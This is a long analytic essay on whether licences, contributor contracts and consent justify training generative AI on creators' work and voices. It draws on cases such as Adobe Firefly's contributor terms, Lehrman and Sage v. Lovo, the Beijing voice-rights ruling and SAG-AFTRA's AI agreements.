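An ideal opt-out would fix all these faults. Before copying anything, developers would tell each rights holder what they planned to do, in words that person understood. Rights holders would have plenty of time to object. One free objection would cover every copy of the work, and every developer would comply with it.

Notifying owners and letting them opt out would answer the objection about unforeseen use for everyone the notice reached. It would also answer the complaint of unlicensed copying. In Europe, the text and data mining exception would make the copying lawful, and apart from the law, an owner who read the notice and chose not to reply would have little reason to complain. Neither answer covers owners who have died or cannot be found.

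The ideal opt-out would do little for anyone else with a complaint. The notice goes to the rights holder, so an agency's silence would still count as permission to use its photographers' work, and the people in the pictures would have no say. An illustrator who opted out would still compete with a generator trained on other people's drawings. If her work is distinctive enough for developers to want it, though, she could ask for payment in exchange for not opting out.

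The ideal opt-out also loses most of its cost advantage, because a developer who can write to every owner before copying can ask for permission in the same letter. The only remaining difference is how the developer treats owners who don't reply.

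## Licences: who had the right to say yes

A developer who asks for permission before copying usually asks a company. Agencies, publishers and employers hold the rights in a large share of professional pictures and recordings, and they can license thousands at once. The makers may have signed a general contract with that company years earlier, and some of them object that it sold something they never gave it:

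1. A company can license a work only for uses that it has the right to permit.
2. If someone outside the company made the work, that right comes from the maker's contract.
3. The maker's contract did not give the company the right to permit training.
4. So the developer has no valid licence.

The first premise follows from the ordinary legal rule that a seller cannot pass on more rights than it has. A developer who pays the wrong company in good faith has still copied without permission. Disputes are nearly always about the third premise, and settling them means reading the old contract closely.

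If the third premise is false, the licence is valid and this objection fails, but the maker may still not have agreed to the training. Rentz, for example, would be in that position if Getty licensed the Nolan portrait to a developer.

### What Adobe's contributors signed

Adobe launched its image generator Firefly in March 2023 and advertised it as a "commercially safe" alternative to models trained on scraped pictures. It said it had trained Firefly on pictures from Adobe Stock (its own marketplace), openly licensed works and works whose copyright had expired. On launch day, Willison accepted in *Adobe made an AI image generator* that Adobe had the licences, but expected complaints from artists who had not anticipated that their work would be used to train models.

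Adobe Stock contributors complained within months. Dean Samed, a British digital artist with more than 2,000 images on Adobe Stock, said in VentureBeat's *Adobe Stock creators aren’t happy with Firefly* that he had received no notice of the training. He thought it unfair even if the terms he had signed allowed it. Rob Dobi, who had photographed abandoned buildings for 20 years, said Firefly's pictures of such places could pass for his. Eric Urquhart had joined in 2012, when "no one was thinking about AI". Adobe Stock did not open until 2015, after Adobe had bought an agency called Fotolia, so Urquhart presumably signed his first contract with a different company.

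Adobe's agreement leaves the copyright with the contributor and gives Adobe a non-exclusive licence. The photographer is usually both maker and rights holder, so the dispute is about how far the licence reaches. In July 2016, Adobe (2016) introduced a version with the relevant clause under the heading "License We Need to Promote Your Work". Adobe could use the pictures for the "sole purposes" of running the site, presenting, marketing, archiving and protecting the work, and "developing new features and services". The terms also applied to everything a contributor had already uploaded. By June 2018, Adobe (2018) had changed the heading to "Licenses for Adobe" and dropped the word "sole". Adobe (2024) kept the clause and still did not mention training, more than a year after Firefly's launch.

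Adobe argues that Firefly is a new service, and the clause's literal wording supports this. A contributor can answer that the clause lists what an agency does to sell pictures, and that judges often interpret general words in a list by the words around them. A better search tool fits that list more easily than an image generator that replaces the pictures. The 2016 heading makes this argument fairly strong, but it is much weaker under the 2018 wording. The German rule that limits a contract to its purpose would also help contributors, though those who live in Germany sign separate terms.

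Diversity Photos, an agency that collects pictures of people whom stock photography had neglected, took the question to arbitration. PetaPixel's *He Tried to Stop Adobe From Training its AI* (2026) gives the account of the agency's founder, Gerald Carter; Adobe did not respond to the magazine. Carter signed the contributor agreement in 2018, and in June 2023 he asked Adobe to remove his nearly 12,000 images from the training data and negotiate a separate licence. That October, Adobe told him that the 2018 agreement already allowed the training. Carter understood the relevant clause to mean new features "to promote my work", but those words are his interpretation and do not appear in the June 2018 text.

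The arbitrator ruled for Adobe on every claim except negligence, which Carter had dropped. In that claim, he argued that Adobe displayed his pictures without watermarks, which let other AI companies take them. He dropped it when it would have cost $24,000 just to have the arbitrator consider whether he could afford the proceedings. Adobe has asked a court to confirm the award, and Carter wants the court to set it aside. A confirmed award would bind only the two parties, though Carter fears it would set a precedent. The award shows that Adobe's interpretation can win in a procedure where, according to Carter, neither side had to hand over documents.

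Adobe offered Carter a bonus of $1,173.93, about ten cents a picture, and he refused it. The company has paid contributors a bonus every year since September 2023, when Adobe (2023) announced the first one and said the agreement already covered the training. Adobe (2024) based that year's payment on how many of a contributor's works it had approved and how often customers had licensed them. In the FAQ for the fourth payment, Adobe (2026) describes the bonus as discretionary and says contributors cannot opt out. The bonus is therefore not the price of a licence, since Adobe claims the same right to train whether or not a contributor accepts the money.

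### Pictures from rival generators

In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from other companies' generators, including Midjourney. These images made up about 5 percent of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. If Adobe used the roughly 300 million Adobe Stock items that VentureBeat mentions, that share would be about 15 million images.

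Adobe reportedly trained its Firefly image generator on images made with Midjourney and other rival generators. Customers of those generators had uploaded the images to Adobe Stock, which accepts machine-made images, so Adobe did not scrape them. According to MarketBeat's *Adobe’s Firefly Image Generator Was Reportedly Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* (2024), uploaders had to label such images but did not have to name the generator, and some Adobe employees opposed using them for training.

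An illustrator's work can influence Firefly even if she has never dealt with Adobe. For example, Midjourney could train on drawings from her website without asking her, and one of its customers could type her name, get a picture in her style and upload it to Adobe Stock. The customer would promise, as every contributor must, that they own the rights or have the necessary licences. Adobe could then train Firefly on the picture under the contributor agreement. Adobe has a contract for every image in its collection, but neither Adobe, Midjourney nor the customer would have one with the illustrator.

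The contributor's promise to Adobe is weak. American copyright does not protect a picture that a machine made without human authorship, so a contributor who generated the picture may own nothing to license. Midjourney's terms also forbid training other models on its output, as The Decoder notes. If the promise proves false, the contributor must compensate Adobe, which protects Adobe's finances but gives the illustrator no chance to grant or refuse permission. The same weakness applies when someone uploads another person's photograph.

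Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images* quotes Adobe's defence that only "a very small subset" of submissions were AI-made, and that moderators check all submissions for protected material, recognisable characters and artists' names. A post quoted by Creative Bloq disputes this, alleging that many generated images in the collection had artists' names in their metadata, including those of plaintiffs in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

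The illustrator would probably lose a copyright claim against Adobe, because Adobe copied the customer's picture, not hers. She would need to show that the generated picture reproduces her expression, and a similar style is not enough. Training on another model's output therefore avoids most of the legal risk. But the rival's model learned from her drawings, and Firefly learned from that model's pictures, so Adobe can no longer claim that Firefly derives nothing from scraped work. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet drew a similar distinction in Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). She thought the images probably did not make Firefly less safe for customers but did undermine its claim to be different from its competitors.

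Adobe sells Firefly on the premise that permission matters, so it cannot easily dismiss the 5 percent by arguing that human illustrators also learn from work they have no licence for. Someone who thinks training needs no permission has no reason to care about the 5 percent.

AI-made uploads can still end up in Adobe's training data, since its 2026 bonus covers those "considered for training". EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the official form covers only synthetic data that the developer made or ordered. Adobe's (2025) summary for Firefly Image Model 5, which trained on more than a billion images, accordingly names only Adobe's own models under that heading. For a video model released in August 2026, Adobe (2026) says that unnamed vendors used "proprietary workflows and models" to alter some material, so outsiders cannot tell what those models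 were trained on.

The recent lawsuits against Adobe over training concern language models. Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) describes one over SlimLM, a family of small text models. In *Tanzer v Adobe Inc* (2026), book authors cite Firefly as the better example, because Adobe pays the makers of its training images every year but has paid the authors nothing. A shareholder suit filed in June 2026 attacks the claim that Firefly is "commercially safe", according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but the allegation reportedly rests on SlimPajama, a text dataset. Adobe's products now also include outside generators, such as Google's, according to its *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026), and Adobe Stock's contracts give no assurance to customers who use them.

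### Shutterstock and Getty

Shutterstock, another large picture agency, sells datasets to developers, including OpenAI under a six-year agreement. It too relies on a general clause, which lets it develop new features and products, according to its help page (Shutterstock, 2024). It began selling datasets in July 2021 but gave contributors no way to opt out until January 2023, eighteen months later, and the opt-out covers only future datasets. Contributors share an average of 20 percent of the revenue from data licences, in proportion to how much of their work a customer bought. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports an estimate by Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION, that the median payment in 2023 was $0.0069 an image.

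Only about 1 percent of contributors had opted out by November 2023, according to Shutterstock (2023). Few people change any default setting, though the company presents the figure as a sign that it respects contributors' choices. Carter refused, and says he returned a five-figure sum in 2021 because Shutterstock wanted to train its own model on Diversity Photos' pictures. Shutterstock also bars contributors from uploading AI-made images to its main library, which blocks the route by which Midjourney's pictures entered Firefly's training data.

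Getty promised contributors a share of the revenue from the image generator it trained on its own library. In June, Getty Images (2026) announced an agreement that lets OpenAI show its pictures in ChatGPT. Under this display licence, ChatGPT fetches a photograph and shows it to a user, who still needs Getty's permission to reproduce it. When a photograph is used for training, customers never see it. A display licence can end cleanly when OpenAI stops showing the pictures, but the effects of training remain after the contract ends.

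Getty and OpenAI have not published the exact terms of their deal, but it does not let OpenAI train on the pictures, according to Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*. Gould points out that this also keeps Getty's pictures from improving a potential competitor. The limit on training matters a good deal to a photographer with an old general contract. Agencies have always shown pictures to possible buyers, so a clause about distribution and marketing plausibly covers display in a chatbot, but it covers training much less clearly.

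Getty did not explain in its announcement what photographers will earn from the deal or whether they can stay out of it. The company is now in bankruptcy but has said it will pay contributors in full, according to Fstoppers' *Will Getty Contributors Get Paid in Bankruptcy?* (2026). A court is due to consider its plan on 16 and 17 December. If the agency's ownership changes, a company that its photographers never chose may decide what to license.

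Gould suggests that collecting societies, such as Britain's Design and Artists Copyright Society, could sell developers blanket licences and pass the fees to their members. Artists join these societies to have their work licensed, but a society would still need a mandate from them that covers training.

### The narrator in Beijing

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case in which the licensor plainly owned the recordings. According to Global Times' *Court rules on China's first AI voice rights case*, Yin, a professional voice artist, had recorded audiobooks for a media company. Yin later found videos on popular apps narrated in what sounded like Yin's voice, and traced the narration to a text-to-speech app.

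The media company had commissioned the recordings and owned their copyright. It gave the audio to a software company, with permission to use, copy and modify it in products for commercial or other purposes, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). The software company built a synthetic voice from Yin's recordings alone and sold it on a cloud platform. The app's operator got it through a reseller. Yin had not agreed to any of this and sued all five companies.

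The court treated the voice as a personal interest of the speaker, separate from the copyright in any recording. Under China's Civil Code, the copyright owner of a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it, and the Code extends the protection of portraits to voices. The court held that this protection covers a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise the speaker from the timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation, as WIPO's summary explains. Yin's voice was recognisable, so the media company's copyright gave it no power to authorise the synthesis, a point that ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024) also stresses.

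Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan (about $34,500), based on the circumstances of the infringement, the value of similar products and how often people had played the narration. The software company and the app's operator had to apologise. The operator owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had good reason to think the product was authorised. In May 2025 China's Supreme People's Court chose the judgment as a "typical case", a signal to lower courts to follow it.

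The decision shows how the third premise can be true even if the contract is as broad as possible. The media company could permit any use of the recordings, but it did not own Yin's voice. The court's reasoning depends on Yin's voice being recognisable, though, so if a developer had mixed Yin's audiobooks with recordings of thousands of other people and no output sounded like Yin, Yin would probably have had no claim under this judgment. Yin could not have sued over the copying either, since the media company owned the copyright.

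### Public-domain collections and certificates

A developer can avoid old contracts by using only works that nobody has to license. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues collected about 70 million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr and trained the CommonCanvas image generators on them. People who compared the results rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, though the dataset was only about 3 percent as large as the English part of LAION-5B. In 2024 Spawning, the company behind Have I Been Trained, released Public Domain 12M, a set of 12.4 million pictures that are out of copyright or whose owners have given them to the public domain. Many come from museums and Wikimedia Commons.

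Such collections can, like Firefly, depend indirectly on unlicensed pictures. The Flickr photographs used for CommonCanvas were all openly licensed, but most had no useful caption, so the team generated captions with BLIP-2, a model trained largely on unlicensed pictures from LAION.

The licence labels can also be wrong. Anyone can upload another person's photograph to Flickr and mark it as free to use. For Firefly, Adobe collected Flickr images labelled as public domain and also used Open Images, a Google collection of Flickr photographs. Google asks users to check each picture's licence. Whether copyright has expired also depends on the country. A drawing that a German illustrator published in 1925 is out of copyright in the United States, but if she died in 1970, it stays protected in Germany until the end of 2040.

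Certification gives customers some assurance without making them read the contracts. The composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded the non-profit Fairly Trained in 2024. It certifies models whose developers do not rely on fair use or a similar exception. Training data must be provided under contract by a party with the right to provide it for training, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. Developers must also investigate the rights in their data and keep records of what they used.

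The certifiers review a developer's written account of its data and procedures. They do not trace each picture back to its maker, which would be impossible for a large collection, so they could miss pictures uploaded by someone who had no right to license them. If someone other than the maker holds the rights, the rules do not require anyone to ask the maker. A publisher that bought an illustrator's drawings outright in 2009 could license them to a certified developer without telling her. The certificate is therefore good evidence against unlicensed copying, but weak evidence of what the makers wanted.

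### A work sold outright

The developer's best defence is that the publisher needs no further agreement from the illustrator:

1. Someone who freely signs a general contract accepts every use that the contract allows, including uses nobody thought of.
2. The maker freely signed such a contract.
3. The contract allows training.
4. So the maker has no ground for complaint about the training.

There is a good case for the first premise, because a general contract divides risk. The agency or publisher may pay for work that never earns anything, and in return it keeps the benefit if an unexpected market appears. The second premise depends on the maker's knowledge and bargaining power, which matter for consent. The third is disputable for a licence like Adobe's and easiest to defend when the maker has sold all rights in the work.

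Suppose an illustrator sold a publisher all rights to her drawings in 2009, for a flat fee she was happy with, and the publisher now licenses them for training. She can't complain that the wrong company gave permission, because only the publisher had the rights. Her complaint that she didn't foresee this use is also weak. She sold the drawings outright, so she has no more say over their use than someone who sells a house has when the buyer turns it into a hotel.

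She might reply that she sold the publisher forty drawings, and that it never paid for a model that can draw new mushrooms in her style. But she never had the right to withhold her style, and the publisher could always have hired another illustrator to imitate it. Her remaining complaint is that a machine does this far more cheaply. That is an objection about competition, and it would be just as strong if the model had learned her style from someone else's imitations.

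Yin's recordings were bought out just as completely, but the defence fails in that case. Selling a recording does not sell the speaker's voice, at least in a legal system that protects voices, so the publisher cannot pass on any right to it. The voice actors who sued Lovo in New York are in a similar position under American law. A buyout therefore settles the matter only when the model takes nothing from the maker that the sale left out, which is usually true of drawings but not of voices that listeners can recognise.

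A narrator could include their voice in the sale of a recording through a contract that names speech synthesis, describes the product and sets a price for it. This would go beyond a rights holder's permission, because the narrator would be permitting use of the voice as well as the recording.

### What a clean licence ends

A clean licence would explicitly permit training, come from a party whose contract with the maker clearly gave it the right to grant that permission, and cover every item in the dataset, including any picture or caption produced by another model. With such a licence, complaints that the work was copied without permission or licensed by the wrong party would both fail.

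The objection about unforeseen use would no longer apply to makers who explicitly agreed to training, or who sold their work outright knowing that they were giving up every use. It would still apply to someone who signed Adobe's terms in 2016 if a court decided that "new features and services" was broad enough to cover Firefly, because that person would have given legally sufficient permission for something neither side had described.

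Yin's complaint would survive any licence from the media company. The illustrator with the mushroom drawings would still have to compete with the model. Carter gave permission by signing standard terms that he could not negotiate. Whether that counts as consent depends on what he knew when he signed and whether he could realistically have refused.

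## Consent: what a maker must know and be free to refuse

When Carter signed Adobe's standard terms, nobody had told him about an image generator, because Adobe did not have one. Makers in his position object that such a signature is not consent:

1. A developer who trains on a maker's work or imitates a maker's voice needs the maker's consent.
2. Agreement counts as consent only if the maker understood the use, agreed to that use in particular, was free to refuse, was capable of deciding, and can later withdraw.
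3. The maker's agreement failed at least one of these conditions.
4. So the developer did not have the consent it needed.

The first premise goes beyond copyright law, which requires only the rights holder's permission. It is strongest for voices, for the reasons the Beijing court gave in Yin's case, and weakest for drawings that an illustrator sold outright.

### The five conditions

The conditions for valid consent come from medical ethics and data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

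A maker is informed if she knows the facts that would affect her decision. A narrator would want to know who the developer is, whether her recordings will help train a general model or produce a copy of her voice, who will be able to use the result, and what she will earn. She doesn't need to understand neural networks, just as a patient doesn't need a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy to consent to an operation.

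Consent is specific if it covers the particular use, not just a category that includes it. Biobanks relax this condition by accepting broad consent, but they add safeguards that a standard contract lacks.

A maker is free to refuse if they can say no without a penalty that the other side has no right to impose. The hardest question about consent is what counts as such a penalty.

Competence is the ability to understand a decision and make it. Professionals seldom lack it, but children may. A parent can agree to let an eight-year-old record an audiobook, but the child may be an adult by the time someone trains a model on the recording, so there is a good case for asking that person for consent then.

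The option to withdraw is the most disputed condition. People who sell a house cannot take it back, and contracts are useful largely because they bind. But a volunteer in a medical trial can leave at any time, because the trial uses the volunteer's body. A synthetic voice is closer to the trial, since it keeps producing new speech that sounds like a particular person, while a drawing used once in training is closer to the sale. Withdrawal should at least stop new uses. Whether it can also remove a work from a trained model is partly a technical question.

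A signature is evidence of consent, but a contract can bind a maker to something she never consented to. Consent depends on what she understood and wanted, whereas courts usually hold people to terms they signed without reading, because the other party has to be able to rely on the document. A company can also often transfer its contracts to a buyer, even though a maker who trusted that company with her voice may not trust the buyer.

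### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr to a buyer that turned out to be Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their account, which he had to treat as true because Lovo was asking him to dismiss the case before trial.

In October 2019 a Fiverr user called "tomlsg", whom the actors believe to be Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage to read test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked what the recordings were for, he replied that they would stay inside the company and "will not require rights of any sort". She earned $400. In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman for $1,200. Before Lehrman delivered anything, he asked for and received the user's guarantee that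 the company would use the scripts only for its research project.

In July 2023 the actors Lehrman and Sage listened to an episode of *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, and heard a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and a copy of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman".

On these facts, the actors' consent was not informed. They did not know who was buying the recordings or why, and they say they had no idea what speech synthesis was. They agreed specifically to internal tests and academic research, and a commercial voice clone is neither. Nobody seems to have pressed them to accept the work, and both were competent adults who asked sensible questions first. When their lawyer objected in August 2023, Lovo answered that its use was "fully permissioned" but that it had removed the voices anyway. The actors say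 the voices stayed on sale.

They had also accepted Fiverr's terms of service, which let the buyer of a voice-over use it forever for almost anything except commercials. Lovo argued that these terms licensed the training. Oetken thought it plausible that the private messages overrode the standard terms. If Lehrman had not asked his questions, Lovo would have had a much better claim to a licence, even though he would have known no more about its plans.

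Oetken ruled on the claims in July 2025:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages limited the use, and a screen name can serve as a signature |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Goes ahead | Commercial use of a person's voice needs written consent, and a recognisable clone counts as that voice |
| New York consumer law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised its subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
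| Copyright: Sage's own recording | Goes ahead | Lovo played part of it to promote its product |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain how training works or which right it infringed |
| Copyright: the cloned voices, and customers' use of them | Dismissed | Imitating a recording does not copy its sounds |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service and did not use them as a brand |
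| Federal trademark law: false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold a licence does not concern the nature of the product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

The claim under the Civil Rights Law comes closest to the objection about consent, because the statute requires the speaker's written consent, and a licence from the recording's owner would not be enough. Oetken saw no reason to exclude synthetic voices from a law meant to protect people's identity. He refused to treat the voices as trademarks partly because Sage could then have sued a new actor who happened to sound like her.

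The failure of the fraud claim is more surprising, since the deception is what made the actors' agreement uninformed. New York law compensates fraud victims only for out-of-pocket losses, and Lovo had paid the agreed price. The actors can still sue for breach of contract over the broken promises, but they would have no such claim if nobody had thought to ask for those promises.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 that described the training in more detail, and Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss that claim for good. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo argued that it had only converted the recordings into spectrograms, charts that contain no sounds. This argument looks weak because the statute covers copies that "directly or indirectly recapture" the recorded sounds, and software can turn a spectrogram back into speech.

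Lovo also argued that its use was transformative, and therefore fair, partly because the actors had never intended the recordings for training AI. If judges accepted this, a developer could cite a maker's lack of consent in its defence. The argument has some logic within copyright law, where a new purpose counts in the user's favour. It also suggests that fair use is the wrong doctrine for protecting consent.

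Oetken never ruled on these arguments. He extended the time for gathering evidence, eventually to 5 May 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *lerhman v lovo*. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the business's assets, on 27 May, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Oetken stayed the case the next day and adjourned every deadline, including the 16 June hearing on the training claim.

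Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure presumably leaves out anything Lovo might owe the actors. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* describes the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing. Lehrman and Sage could therefore win every remaining claim and still recover almost nothing.

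Larger companies now face similar claims. In August 2026, Google and Meta asked federal judges to dismiss lawsuits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

### A voice recorded for translation

Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded about 10,000 sentences in 2018 for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese state-backed research body, to use in translations (BBC News, *Actor sues TikTok for using her voice in viral tool*). In November 2020 she discovered that TikTok was using her voice for its text-to-speech feature, which reads out whatever a user types. It has never become clear how the recordings reached TikTok.

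Standing sued TikTok's parent company in New York in May 2021. Her *Complaint* relied on her right of publicity, federal trademark law, unfair competition and New York consumer law. TikTok replaced the voice within weeks, as Schroeder reported in *TikTok adds new text-to-speech voice after original actor sues*. The two sides settled that September, and Standing's lawyer called it an "amicable resolution", according to Know Your Meme's *TikTok Settles Its Lawsuit With Original Text-to-speech Voice Actress*. Neither side disclosed the terms, and no judge ruled on her claims.

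Standing knew more than Lehrman and Sage did. According to her complaint, as summarised by Law Street Media, her work for the institute "related to 'text to speech' and artificial intelligence technology", so she probably expected a machine to speak in her voice. She says she had no contract that let the institute pass the files to anyone else, and she objected to videos in which her voice used "foul and offensive language". Her agreement was not specific enough, because she had accepted the technology but not the company using it or the words it spoke.

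Susan Bennett found in 2011 that recordings she had made for another company had become the voice of Apple's assistant Siri. She was paid for the recording session but not for the use of her voice as Siri, according to Vice's *This TikTok Lawsuit Is Highlighting How AI Is Screwing Over Voice Actors*. A useful description of the intended use should therefore name the product and its operator, and specify who will choose the words the voice speaks.

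### What the actors' union negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has written several of these conditions into its contracts. Its 2024 agreement with the major record labels requires clear consent before a label releases a recording that uses a digital replica of a singer's voice. The label must also give specific details of the intended use and pay at least a minimum rate. The union's stricter agreement that August with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertising, lets performers set their own price for a replica, at or above the union minimum, and requires their consent for each advertisement. Under such a rule, Standing could have turned down the videos she objected to.

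Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and stayed out for almost a year. The contract they ratified in July 2025 requires disclosure and consent for digital replicas. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so a company can't replace a striking actor with a replica.

These terms mainly concern replicas. The union has made less progress on the use of recordings to improve general models that never sound like any one performer. In the 2023 film and television contract, studios did not accept a consent rule for training and agreed only to regular meetings about generative AI. The union's October 2024 agreement with Ethovox, a company founded by voice actors, does cover training. Performers who contribute to its base model receive a session fee and then a share of revenue for as long as the model uses their voices.

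Under these agreements, performers can withdraw consent only for future works. The union's January 2024 deal with Replica Studios, which made synthetic voices for games, required that performers be able to opt out of the use of their voices in new works. Their voices would remain in games already on sale. This is a reasonable compromise between a sale, which is final, and a medical trial, which participants can leave at any time, because the studio can rely on finished work and performers can keep their voices out of new work.

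The Replica deal also angered some voice actors, who said nobody had consulted them, while the union said affected members had approved it. But the deal set minimum terms for performers who chose to sign up with Replica, and each of them still had to agree individually.

California has extended part of this protection to people outside the union. Since January 2025, a contract clause that lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person has been unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A vague clause can still bind a performer who had a lawyer. The rule covers only voices and likenesses, so it doesn't help an illustrator whose contract allows "new features and services".

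### When refusing costs the job

Suppose a publisher offers a narrator the next audiobook in a series only if she lets it build a synthetic copy of her voice. The contract describes the copy accurately, and she expects the copy to replace her within a few years. She signs because she needs the work.

1. Consent that someone gives under coercion is not valid.
2. A narrator who agrees because she would otherwise lose the work is coerced.
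3. So her consent is not valid.

The usual reply to the second premise is that people can validly consent even when they have no attractive alternative, as a patient can to an operation he will die without. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal coerces people only if it threatens to leave them worse off than they have a right to be. By that test, the publisher would coerce the narrator if it had already contracted her for ten books and threatened to cancel five of them. If it has promised her nothing, it is only setting a condition on an offer it was free not to make.

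Serena Olsaretti, another philosopher, sets a stricter test in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. If one publisher insists on cloning, the narrator can go to another, but if every large publisher does, refusing means leaving the profession. On Olsaretti's view, her agreement is then not voluntary, even though no publisher has threatened her.

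The patient is a problem for this view, because he has no acceptable alternative either, yet the surgeon may still operate. A defender can answer that the surgeon did not cause the illness and operates for the patient's benefit, while the publishers together created the narrator's predicament and profit from it. That is a good reason to blame the publishers, but it doesn't show that her agreement is void. If it were void, a narrator with few options could never make a binding deal over her own voice, even one she wanted, and careful developers would avoid her.

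Wertheimer's test is therefore the better guide to whether the narrator has given permission. Permission can be valid even when the bargain is unfair. To answer the complaint fully, a publisher would offer the same narration job, at the same fee, to people who refused the cloning clause. Anyone could then check whether those who refused kept getting work. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract did not stop studios from making consent a condition of hiring, and critics inside the union attacked it for that before the members voted.

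A single narrator who refuses consent loses the job, but a union can organize all of a publisher's narrators to refuse together, which leaves the publisher with nobody to read its books.

### The narrator who would have said yes

Suppose a company clones the voice of a narrator, Nadia, without asking her. She finds out a year later and says truthfully that she would have agreed for $2,000. The company apologises and pays her $2,000 with interest. Is anything still wrong?

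Hypothetical consent sometimes justifies acting without actual consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient, but doctors rely on it because they cannot ask. The company could have emailed Nadia, so it cannot justify itself the same way by arguing that she is now exactly where she would have been if it had asked.

Her price also depended on terms that nobody discussed. She might have excluded political advertisements or insisted on a two-year limit. Similarly, Standing would not have minded the use if TikTok had paid her, according to Input's *TikTok is being sued by the voice of its viral text-to-speech feature*, but she objected to strangers making her voice say anything they liked. A later fee could not have given her any say over videos people had already posted.

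The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of an owner who, not knowing a painting's value, would have sold it for $100 on Monday. That does not entitle a buyer to insist on that price on Wednesday, after the owner has learned what the painting is worth. What someone would have accepted may help to show that a price was fair, but it doesn't create an agreement.

Suppose also that Nadia would have accepted exactly the uses the company made of her voice, for that fee. The company still wronged her, because it made a decision that was hers to make. If she really doesn't mind, the wrong is small, like that of a neighbour who borrows your car without asking and returns it with a full tank and a fair rent. If the company used only a few of her clips in a speech recogniser trained on thousands of people, the wrong is close to nothing.

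The stronger reason for asking Nadia is that the company did not know what she would say. If it could pay afterwards whenever a maker would have agreed, it would have little reason to ask, and it would clone the voices of people who would have refused at any price. In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished rights that others must buy from a willing owner from rights that others may take if they pay compensation. A later payment turns the first kind into the second. That may be acceptable for millions of web photographs, where asking is very expensive, but a company that clones one voice has only one person to ask.

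### What ideal consent would answer

Suppose a developer asked every maker for consent, described the product and its operator, accepted refusals without penalty, and stopped new uses when anyone withdrew. The objections about defective consent and unforeseen use would then fail, because each maker would have agreed to this specific use. A narrator who consented could no longer object that a machine speaks in her voice, because she is both the maker and the person recorded. A photographer's consent, however, would not resolve the objections of the people in the pictures, because it is not their consent.

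Ideal consent would not always make the copying lawful. Even if Yin had agreed to the synthetic voice, the software company would still have needed permission from the media company that owned the recordings. If the maker owns the copyright, a single document can contain both the consent and the licence. Otherwise, the developer needs consent from the maker and a licence from the copyright owner, and either can refuse.

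A narrator who refuses would keep her recordings out of the model, and the developer could not sell a copy of her voice. But the developer could still sell copies of the voices of narrators who agreed, and a publisher could use one of those instead of hiring her.

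## The people in the photographs and recordings

A photographer can license her wedding pictures for training and consent to it herself, but the guests in them have agreed to nothing. They own no right in the pictures, and most never learn where the files went. Their objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a claim over certain uses of their face or voice, whoever owns the picture or recording.
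2. Nobody else can give up that claim for them.
3. Training an image or speech model is one of those uses.
4. The people in the pictures or recordings did not agree to it.
5. So a developer who trains on them wrongs them, even with a valid copyright licence.

Courts accepted the first two premises long before generative AI. In 1985 an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a Ford commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency licensed the song from its copyright owner and hired one of Midler's former backing singers to sound like her. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court in California held that Midler could sue. The agency had permission to use the song, but it also needed her permission to imitate her famous and distinctive voice to sell cars.

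The third premise is harder to defend, because a model can learn from a face or voice without ever producing anything that resembles it.

### Four kinds of protection

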